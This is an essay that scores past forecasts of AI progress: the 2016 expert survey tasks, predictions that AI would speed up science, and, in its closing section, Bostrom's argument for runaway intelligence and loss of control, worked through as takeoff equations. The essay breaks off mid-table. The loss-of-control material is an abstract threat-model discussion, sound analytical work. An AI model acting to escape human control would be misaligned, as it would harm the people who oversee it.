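Levermore called this a fairly good job and tested it by moving the dates. Respondents would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

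Rounding, which Levermore worried was unfair to the respondents, makes little difference. Drawing straight lines between the dates instead gives a score of 0.22. Moving the dates then worsens the score less, to 0.23 if they are later and 0.25 if they are earlier.

Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved, but had no idea which ones, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the respondents' 0.21. The respondents had a good sense of how much progress to expect in six years, but their views on which tasks would come first barely improved their score.

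### The doubtful marks

Levermore's first version gave a score of 0.19. It changed because readers of *Scoring forecasts* disputed several marks, and two of them moved.

One was StarCraft II, a strategy game. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players in 2019, but not the very best, and it didn't play from a video of the screen as the task required. Levermore first counted the task as met and then withdrew the mark. Another reader thought the task could be marked either way, since DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act and an unrestricted version might well have won. The other change was to the task of explaining a program's moves in a game, which Levermore accepted after ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, explained its own moves in Scrabble.

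The most awkward case was the task of writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore marked it as not met, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or less, but conceded that counting Microsoft's newer Bing chatbot would be reasonable. That would make 11 tasks met and raise the respondents' score to 0.24, most of the way from "fairly good" to the 0.25 that a constant 50% guess would get.

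Readers also argued about the coding task, which was to write a sorting program in Python given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. The models that could do it had trained on huge amounts of public code, including sorting programs. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives when someone uses it, which seems the more natural reading.

### A good record, or a lucky one?

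The blogger Scott Alexander scored the survey separately in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that respondents had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. He at first thought the accuracy "mind-boggling", but the next survey changed his mind.

In the summer of 2022 Grace's team put the same questions to a new group of researchers. By 2023 AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than this group expected, and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that soon. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and could do five tasks that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019.

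Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, regardless of the current year. Someone who always says "about six years" will look prescient if asked six years before a breakthrough and foolish if asked the month before. The evidence partly fits this explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years. The many 2016 answers of exactly ten years also fit.

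### Mathematics came decades early

The Putnam is a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, so hard that many entrants score close to zero. In the 2016 survey, researchers who answered with dates gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. Those who answered with probabilities gave it a 5% chance by 2026. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90.

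Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do research mathematics by 2066, which meant routinely proving theorems worthy of a top journal without help, and also coming up with the theorems. AI systems proved many open theorems in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, the forecaster judged that the prediction had failed, though with more ambiguity than expected. Whether AI can do the full task is still debatable, because people usually choose the problems.

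The Putnam forecast was the worse of the two, because the result came more than five years before the date by which respondents gave it a 10% chance. They had given top theorems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2026, so they considered that result unlikely but possible. Oddly, the 10% date for the student contest was later than the one for original research, but different people answered the two questions.

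Later respondents corrected only part of this error. The 2022 group moved the forecast for the Putnam to 2027, which was close, and the forecast for top theorems to 2037. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), based on a survey a year later, reported an even chance within 22 years for top theorems and within 27 years for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

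A likely reason for the early arrival is that computers can check many mathematical answers, so a model can practise on vast numbers of problems and learn from the results. Respondents may instead have judged difficulty by how few people can do the work.

### Running came on time and folding did not

Three of the tasks need a robot. The first was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. In April 2025 the winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and anyone marking the claim that week would have expected it to fail. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) reports that a year later a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, steering itself. The human half-marathon record is 57 minutes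 and 20 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

Nobody has published the robot's time for 5 kilometres, but it covered 21.1 kilometres in 3,026 seconds, or about 143 seconds per kilometre. At that average pace, 5 kilometres would take 11 minutes and 57 seconds. The fastest people need about 12 and a half minutes on a track. The robot kept up a faster pace for four times the distance, so it is fair to mark the task as met, just within the ten years.

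Folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee looked much easier in 2016 than it does now. Respondents who named years gave machines an even chance of doing it by late 2021 and a 90% chance by 2026. At the CES trade show in January 2026, a folding robot from Dyna Robotics often needed up to five attempts to catch a corner of the cloth, and heise online (2026) wrote that human hands would undoubtedly be much faster. In December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still treated folding a single towel as news.

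The third task was to assemble any Lego set from its instructions with ordinary robot hardware. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2026, and no robot is publicly known to have done it.

The difference between tasks for legs and tasks for hands is larger than the difference between physical and mental tasks. A runner repeats a similar movement thousands of times on a fairly predictable surface, whereas a shirt takes a new shape every time someone picks it up. At the Beijing robot games in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* noted that much work remained before such machines could operate reliably outside the arena. The headline of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls doing the laundry "the real test".

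### Fourteen tasks marked at ten years

The table covers 14 tasks from the four main kinds. The second column shows the median date from people who named years. The third shows the median from people who gave odds, which needs no rounding because it refers directly to 2026.

The strict mark requires a public result that meets the exact wording. The lenient mark also allows a near equivalent, or a task that a leading lab could very probably do if it tried. The number after each mark is the squared gap.

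| Task | Even chance by | Chance by 2026 | State in December 2026 | Strict | Lenient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 50% | Chatbots do this routinely; one reader already accepted it in 2023 | Met, 0.25 | Met, 0.25 | *Scoring forecasts* |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2023 | 25% | Chatbots could do it by 2023 | Met, 0.56 | Met, 0.56 | Alexander |
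| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Achieved by 2022 | Met, 0.25 | Met, 0.25 | Levermore |
| Write a sorting program in Python | 2026 | 50% | Achieved in 2021, after training on similar code | Not met, 0.25 | Met, 0.25 | Alexander |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Pluribus was good enough in 2019 | Met, 0.09 | Met, 0.09 | Alexander |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | 70% | AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players in 2019 | Not met, 0.49 | Met, 0.09 | *Scoring forecasts* |
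| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Success on a standard set of 57 in 2020 | Not met, 0.25 | Met, 0.25 | *Learning to Play* |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Late 2024 | 10% | No known result | Not met, 0.01 | Not met, 0.01 | Alexander, to 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | No known win, but little sign of serious attempts | Not met, 0.81 | Met, 0.01 | *Scoring forecasts*, to 2023 |
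| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | 118 out of 120 | Met, 0.90 | Met, 0.90 | DeepSeek |
| Find and prove top theorems | 2066 | 5% | AI proves them, but people usually choose the problems | Not met, 0.00 | Met, 0.90 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Fold laundry at a shop worker's speed | Late 2021 | 55% | Robots are slower than people | Not met, 0.30 | Not met, 0.30 | heise online |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 57.5% | No known result | Not met, 0.33 | Not met, 0.33 | Alexander, to 2023 |
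| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 30% | A robot ran a half-marathon at a faster pace | Met, 0.49 | Met, 0.49 | Associated Press |

Before rounding, the strict gaps add up to 4.99 and the lenient ones to 4.69:

Strict: 4.99 ÷ 14 = 0.36

Lenient: 4.69 ÷ 14 = 0.34

Both scores are clearly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The total changes little between strict and lenient marking because two large changes nearly cancel out. Lenient marking improves the respondents' score by 0.80 on Angry Birds, which they thought almost certain, and worsens it by 0.90 on top theorems, which they thought almost impossible. The people who named years did about as badly. Their dates, converted to probabilities for 2026, score 0.35 under strict marking and 0.29 under lenient marking.

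These 14 tasks include the most famous misses, which makes the respondents look worse than they were. Leaving out the Putnam, for example, lowers the scores to 0.31 and 0.29. The other 18 tasks should count too, although the evidence on many of them is thinner. Levermore had already marked seven as met, including transcribing speech and grouping unfamiliar images. The remaining 11 include phone banking, imitating a Taylor Swift song and writing a bestseller, and nobody has tested most of them under the survey's conditions.

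With those 11 tasks counted as unmet and the strict marks above, 13 of the 32 tasks are met and the score is 0.26. With all 11 counted as met and the lenient marks, 29 are met and the score is 0.38. Choosing the verdict that best fits the respondents' forecasts on every doubtful task would lower the score to 0.21.

Under strict marking, the total is almost exactly the 13 tasks that the people who gave odds expected, but they were wrong about which ones. Giving every task their average chance of 40% would have scored 0.24, slightly better than their actual answers. Under lenient marking, they also greatly underestimated the total. A fair count probably lies between the two, which would mean AI progressed faster than they expected.

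### Did physical tasks lag?

Adding up the odds for each kind of task gives the number respondents expected, which can then be compared with the number met.

| Kind of task | Expected by 2026 | Met, strict | Met, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code (4) | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Games (5) | 2.9 | 1 | 4 |
| Mathematics (2) | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical (3) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Physical tasks lagged behind language and mathematics, but they were only slightly later than respondents expected. Three tasks are too few to show more than that. If the 2026 half-marathon had taken place a year later, the score would probably have been zero out of three, and the lag would have looked like a general rule.

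Games did worse than physical tasks under strict marking and far better under lenient marking. By 2020, labs had largely won the prestige they wanted from games and turned to language models, so nobody finished the list. In 2023, Levermore guessed that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of these four tasks: Angry Birds, fast Atari learning, low-data Go and laundry.

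### How the date for high-level machine intelligence moved

The survey's most quoted result was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance by 2025. It has not arrived, which is consistent with a 10% chance. The definition covers every task, and machines still can't do some of them, such as folding shirts as fast as a shop worker.

For years the date barely moved. In a 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found an even chance by 2060, with no significant difference from 2016. They also went back to 49 of the original respondents. Then the date jumped:

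| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could use, and GPT-4. The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample had little effect on the answers. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their forecasts after seeing the new systems. The predicted date had barely moved in the previous six years, despite steady research progress.

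The wording of the question still affected the answers in 2023. People who named years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave odds put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though both groups gave shorter estimates than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Panels in 2026 have forecast a narrower milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting events). Both groups estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

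Since this goal leaves out tasks such as laundry and surgery, it should be reached before high-level machine intelligence, yet the experts' date for it is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Different people made the two forecasts, and the experts were predicting when most of their panel would agree that such AI exists, which might take a while. Their dates also assume that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which it has an even chance of happening moves to the late 2050s.

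Other groups expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner, and forecasts still depend at least as much on who is asked as on when they are asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for a version limited to cognitive tasks, among participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most of these participants came through a newsletter and X, and already tended to expect fast progress.

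The revised dates may be better than the old ones, because respondents have seen more. But the 2016 group's record on single tasks gives little reason to trust any survey's date to within a decade. The group's forecast was 25 years too late for the Putnam and at least five years too early for laundry.

### The marks

To fit the five marks, the table counts an even chance as a yes and a 5% chance as a no. This discards the probabilities, so the Brier scores measure the respondents' skill better.

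| Claim | Source and date | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can play poker well enough to win the World Series | Grace and colleagues' survey, 2016 | 2019 | Pluribus beat champions in 2019 | Came true |
| AI can write a high-grade history essay | Same | 2023 | Chatbots could do it by 2023, though early examples got poor grades | Came true |
| Robots can fold laundry as fast as shop workers | Same | Late 2021 | They were still slower in 2026 | Did not come true |
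| A two-legged robot can beat the fastest runners over 5 km | Same | Mid-2026 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 | Came true |
| AI will not match the best Putnam entrants within ten years | Same, from odds of 5% | Mid-2026 | A model scored 118 out of 120, as reported in November 2025 | Did not come true |
| AI can beat the best Angry Birds players | Same | 2020 | No known win, perhaps for lack of trying | Cannot be judged |
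| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Same | 2061 | Not by December 2026 | Not yet due |

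## Predictions that AI would speed up science

The researchers in the 2016 survey predicted when AI would be able to do particular tasks, including two in mathematics. In the same years, other people promised that AI would speed up discovery itself. Several explained how, so we can score the method as well as the result, and the two often deserve different scores.

Speeding up science can mean that AI is a useful tool, that it produces a result no person had, that it does so with little human help, or that science as a whole moves faster. Forecasts of a useful tool or a new result deserve little credit, because both existed before 2014. Biologists had used computers to compare genes for decades, and in 2009 a British team led by Ross King reported that its robot, Adam, had worked out what some yeast genes do. Adam's discoveries were modest, but nobody had made them before. *Towards Robot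 Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes the loop such a machine follows. Software proposes hypotheses from a model of what is known, automated instruments test them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones.

### Machines that read papers

In 2014 DARPA started Big Mechanism, a programme to make computers read research papers on cancer. DARPA's *Big Mechanism* describes software that would extract fragments of cause and effect from the text, join them into larger models, and reason over the models to produce explanations. For example, one paper might report that protein A activates protein B, and another that B switches on gene C. The software would link the two findings and infer that a drug blocking A should reduce C's activity, even if no scientist had read both papers.

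Paul Cohen, who ran the programme, said that it "may be the future of science", according to Defense One's *Big data really needs a 'big mechanism,' DARPA says* (2014). The programme's own page makes a more cautious claim, that automation could change how science is done "to the extent that" computers can build such models. That condition makes the claim almost impossible to refute.

Reading papers turned out to be hard partly because scientists leave so much out. In one biology abstract, a certain pair of joined proteins "is exported from the nucleus by Msn5". A biologist knows that the pair then enters the rest of the cell, but the sentence doesn't make clear whether every form of the pair leaves or whether every form of Msn5 can carry it. A reader may have to search other papers to find out. The programme did produce working software, including INDRA, a Harvard Medical School system that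 assembles models of molecular pathways from papers. INDRA is useful to specialists but falls well short of being the future of science.

IBM (2014) made a bigger promise in August 2014, when it announced a version of its computer Watson for researchers. Watson had beaten the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM said the new version would cut the time needed to test hypotheses "from months to days and days to just hours". The main evidence came from a project with Baylor College of Medicine on p53, a protein involved in many cancers. Watson analysed 70,000 papers on p53, which would take a person reading five a day about 38 years, and the team picked six proteins for new research.

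Time's *IBM Watson's Startling Cancer Coup* reported that researchers also tested Watson by giving it only papers published up to 2003 and asking it which proteins to investigate. It named nine, and scientists discovered seven of them over the next decade. The cutoff was a good way to keep the answers out of Watson's input. But seven out of nine is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a well-read p53 specialist in 2003 might also have named several of them. Scientists found all seven without Watson, so the test could show at most that they might have found them sooner with its help.

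Baylor's scientists used milder language than IBM, calling the work a "proof-of-principle" that "may one day help" researchers, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows promise in automated reasoning, hypothesis generation over complete medical literature* (2014). In April 2019, the medical news site STAT reported that IBM was halting sales of a later product, Watson for Drug Discovery, because of poor financial results. Watson is not known to have led to a major discovery between 2014 and 2019.

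DARPA and IBM were still right that machines would need to take in far more text than a person can. The language models that later worked were trained on huge numbers of papers. However, they learn by predicting the next word and don't build an explicit diagram of causes that a scientist can inspect.

### Trying every hypothesis

In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese biologist who directed Sony's computer science laboratories, proposed building an AI that could make biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The English article gives no deadline, but his Japanese article of March 2016 sets it at 2050 and specifies the prizes for medicine and chemistry. Kitano had earlier founded RoboCup, a robot football contest whose goal is for robots to beat the human world champions by 2050, so the date may have been more of a motivating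 target than an estimate.

Kitano thought that scientific discovery was still a cottage industry because people think of too few explanations and can't read a million papers a year. His machine would generate as many hypotheses as possible, including absurd ones. It would compare each with existing knowledge and data, have robots test those that needed experiments, and add those that passed to its store of knowledge. It would also have to cope with errors and fraud in the papers it read. If 3 papers in 1,000 contradict the rest, they may be mistakes or the first sign of something new.

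Many scientists asked Kitano whether a computer could have the intuition to ask the right question. He answered that asking the right question matters only because careers are short and budgets small, and that a machine able to ask every question will ask the right one along the way. He cited chess as evidence. An early book on AI stated in 1963 that brute force "just won't do" for any but the most trivial problems, but IBM's Deep Blue later beat Garry Kasparov by searching millions of moves.

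The weakness of the argument is that checking ideas can take a lot of time and money. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), Kitano named three ways science differs from a board game: the range of hypotheses is unlimited, the descriptions are often inaccurate, and a test may need a slow and expensive experiment. He expected technology to make all three manageable.

One of his own examples suggests how difficult that is. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize for finding four genes that turn an ordinary cell back into a stem cell, and Kitano presents this as search followed by optimisation. Testing every combination of Yamanaka's 24 candidate genes would have taken almost 17 million experiments (2²⁴), but he made the search short enough to finish by choosing his experiments cleverly. He put in all 24 genes together, saw that it worked, and then left them out one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

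The 2021 article also made the challenge harder by requiring the AI to "win a Nobel Prize by 2050", work with a high degree of autonomy, choose its own topics and produce a continuous flow of discoveries. Winning also depends on the prize rules, under which only people and organisations are eligible. Kitano suggested that the challenge would in practice be met once the Nobel committee was unsure whether a candidate was human. The 2016 wording is better for scoring because it requires a Nobel-quality discovery but not the prize itself.

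### From Go to proteins

Before DeepMind became famous for Go, when its programs were still playing Atari games, Hassabis spoke of building "AI scientists" that would form and test hypotheses about disease, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis aims to create 'artificial intelligence scientists'*. In January 2016 the company hoped that AlphaGo's methods could "one day" be extended to climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. A year later, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) wrote in *DeepMind's work in 2016* that intelligent programs would help discover new scientific knowledge, and that this would need general-purpose systems able to develop their own understanding of a problem "from scratch".

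The success came in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shape of a protein. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes predicting protein shapes as a grand challenge that had stood for fifty years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

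AlphaFold starts with the order of a protein's amino acids and looks up similar chains from other species. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch when the protein is folded. A network trained on about 170,000 measured structures combines many such clues, refines its estimate several times, and gives the position of each atom and a confidence score for each part.

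AlphaFold produced vast numbers of protein structures that no person had worked out, but hardly in the way forecasters had expected. It read no papers, stated no hypotheses and ran no experiments. It relied on decades of measurements, and its designers built knowledge of proteins into the network, so it didn't learn from scratch either. AlphaGo had searched through possible moves and improved by playing against itself, but the team mainly carried deep learning, and their confidence in it, over to AlphaFold.

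Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold. That doesn't meet Kitano's challenge, because the committee honoured two people for building a tool. The October 2025 *Scientific American* article *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* makes the same distinction. King, by then one of the challenge's organisers, told the magazine he was almost certain that AI would become good enough to win, and that the question was whether it would take 10 years or 50. Kitano's deadline is about halfway between those two estimates.

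### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI passed the next threshold, producing a result with little human help, in mathematics and computer science. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

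On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, and the other half was still open in late November. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relied on.

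The same day, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver sets on/off switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ attempts, so ten more switches multiply the work by 1,024. According to the hypothesis, the work must grow exponentially whatever the method, but with the new algorithm it grows more slowly. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic had its own refutation, and wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

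The most famous result needed much more human guidance. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Alpöge started in an easier area of mathematics, then steered Claude towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

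Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he did not publish an ordinary paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

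It is uncertain whether a person had already proved the result. Alessandro Masullo had shared a human-written proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and a draft of more than 900 pages appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the longer draft within hours. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

These results meet Kitano's challenge only on a broad reading, because he was aiming at medicine and there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. But his Japanese article states the goal more generally, as a discovery of Nobel class "or higher", and that autumn's results fit this description 24 years early. They don't fit his stricter 2021 version, because people chose almost all the problems.

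Forecasters with much more recent information also underestimated the pace of progress. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that any more would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

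### The right result by another route

A prediction can be right that a discovery will come by a certain date but wrong about the method that will produce it. Such a prediction is still useful to patients and governments, who mostly care whether the discovery comes, but it would have misled a research agency deciding in 2014 which method to fund.

Such a forecast, like any compound prediction, should get two scores, one for the predicted result and one for the predicted way of reaching it. The second score is the better guide to whether to trust the forecaster's next prediction, because it tests the reasoning.

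It is easier to predict a result than the method that will achieve it, because several methods may achieve the same result. If five independent methods each have a 30% chance of working by a certain date, a prediction that at least one will work has an 83% chance of being right (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% for a prediction that a particular method will work.

A vague description of the method shouldn't earn credit either. Kitano listed computing power, memory and learning among the ingredients of earlier successes, but almost any AI system uses all three. A useful description has to rule out some method that people were seriously considering at the time.

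Kitano's central idea, to generate hypotheses in bulk and check them all, is specific enough to be wrong, and it did fairly well in mathematics. Giving a model 4,000 problems and keeping the 9% that worked is close to what he had in mind, and a computer can check a proof in Lean far more cheaply than a robot can test a drug. But the model relied on what it had learned from human mathematics about which steps were promising, rather than listing every possible proof. This is much closer to the intuition that Kitano expected to become obsolete. He hedged on one point, writing that the machine need not make discoveries the way human scientists do.

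### Has science as a whole become faster?

AI has clearly sped up mathematics. Six months before the Riemann proof, a language model made news by resolving a single well-known conjecture, about distances between points in a plane. Understanding is coming more slowly. Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, and it will take years to extract such ideas from 17 million lines of code.

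The evidence from laboratories consists largely of striking cases. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said that his team described its crystal chemistry to ChatGPT in a page and a half. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but the team would never have thought of a few of them. After three rounds of experiments over two weeks, the team had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported. *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) quotes Yaghi as calling this "progress in two weeks, not 10 years". The comparison is generous, since ten years is the upper end of what a whole project used to take, and Yaghi leads an institute for AI-assisted materials research, but the team still made a large gain on a real problem.

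The AI systems of 2025 were much worse at completing whole projects than specific tasks. A study of 57 AI agents, described in Scientific American, found that they finished specific research tasks about 70% of the time but a whole project, from idea to report, only 1% of the time. Failures compound across steps, so an agent with a 70% chance of completing each of a project's 13 steps would complete all of them about 1% of the time. Better models may have since raised both figures.

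Approvals of new medicines have not clearly accelerated so far. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 41 new drugs in 2014, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. These counts are a poor test of AI, though, because a treatment typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from early research to patients, a figure IBM itself quoted. A drug that began with an AlphaFold structure in 2020 would normally arrive between 2030 and 2035. Coming up with ideas faster also saves only part of this time. If a drug takes 12 years and choosing its target takes one of them, using AI to choose the target in an afternoon would still leave 11 years of work.

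Kitano expected AI to make a series of discoveries "in the near future" that would save millions of lives. If that means five years, the deadline was 2021, when AlphaFold had existed for barely a year. Even now, nobody has shown that discoveries made by AI have saved millions of lives.

The number of papers has grown fast, but it is the least reliable measure. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October its managers limited each person to two submissions a month, explaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

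Some of those extra papers surely contain good work that AI helped people finish sooner. But DARPA, IBM and Kitano all started from the complaint that nobody could keep up with the literature, and AI has made it grow faster. Twice as many papers would add twice as much knowledge only if the average paper were as good as before, and the moderators' experience suggests it isn't.

### The marks

The January 2015 open letter belongs in the table mainly as a warning about vague predictions. The signatories wrote that eradicating disease and poverty was "not unfathomable" (as quoted by the University of Washington), but they described no method and gave no date.

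| Claim | Source and date | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes a Nobel-class discovery in medicine or chemistry | Kitano, March 2016 | 2050 | The 2024 chemistry prize honoured the makers of a tool | Not yet due |
| Same claim, for any field | Same | 2050 | AI solved famous problems in mathematics and computer science in autumn 2026 | Came true |
| Route: generate and test every possible hypothesis | Same | 2050 | Bulk attempts with cheap checking worked in mathematics, but learned judgement guided them | Partly came true |
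| AI discoveries soon save millions of lives | Kitano, spring 2016 | 2021 | No known case on that scale | Did not come true |
| Automated causal models could change how science is done | DARPA, 2014 | None | Specialists got useful software; "could" rules nothing out | Cannot be judged |
| Watson leads researchers to significant breakthroughs | IBM, August 2014 | August 2019 | No known major discovery; IBM halted sales of a later version | Did not come true |
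| An end to disease and poverty is conceivable | Future of Life Institute letter, January 2015 | None | No event could contradict it | Cannot be judged |
| Intelligent programs help to unearth new scientific knowledge | Hassabis and colleagues, January 2017 | End of 2026 | AlphaFold predicted vast numbers of unknown structures | Came true |
| Route: general-purpose systems that learn from scratch | Same | End of 2026 | AlphaFold was specialised; the general models of 2026 learned from human text | Partly came true |

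## Predictions of runaway intelligence and loss of control

Kitano and Hassabis hoped for machines that make discoveries. A machine that can also make discoveries about AI can help build a better version of itself, and this possibility underlies the most famous warnings of 2014–2016. Few of these warnings include a date. They also tend to combine four claims: that machines will match people within a certain time, that they will soon far surpass people, that people will struggle to control them, and that the result could be a catastrophe. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other three, so each needs its own score.

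### Bostrom's growth argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how long a machine would take to get from roughly human level to far above it. Katja Grace, who later ran the 2016 survey, summarised his answer in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide from October 2014. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. His argument uses one equation:

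Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so nobody can test the equation against data. It is still useful for showing how much the conclusion depends on how recalcitrance changes.

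At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the machine. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the machine's own work drives most of its improvement. Grace gave an example of a useful tool far from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come barely any sooner.

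After the crossover, effort grows with intelligence. Suppose the two are proportional (O = aI) and resistance is constant (R = k). Then:

dI/dt = (a/k) × I, so I = I₀ × e^(at/k)

Here I₀ is the starting intelligence and t is time. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long.

Now suppose that resistance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence (R = k/I), so that a machine twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Then:

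dI/dt = (a/k) × I², so I = I₀ ÷ (1 − aI₀t/k)

As t approaches k/(aI₀), the denominator approaches zero and intelligence grows without limit. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes nine months, the second takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings take 18 months in total.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) added a case in which resistance rises with intelligence. In the simplest version, resistance rises in proportion to intelligence and cancels out the growth in effort, so intelligence grows by the same amount every month.

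| Intelligence, compared with the start | Resistance constant | Resistance falls | Resistance rises |
|---|---|---|---|
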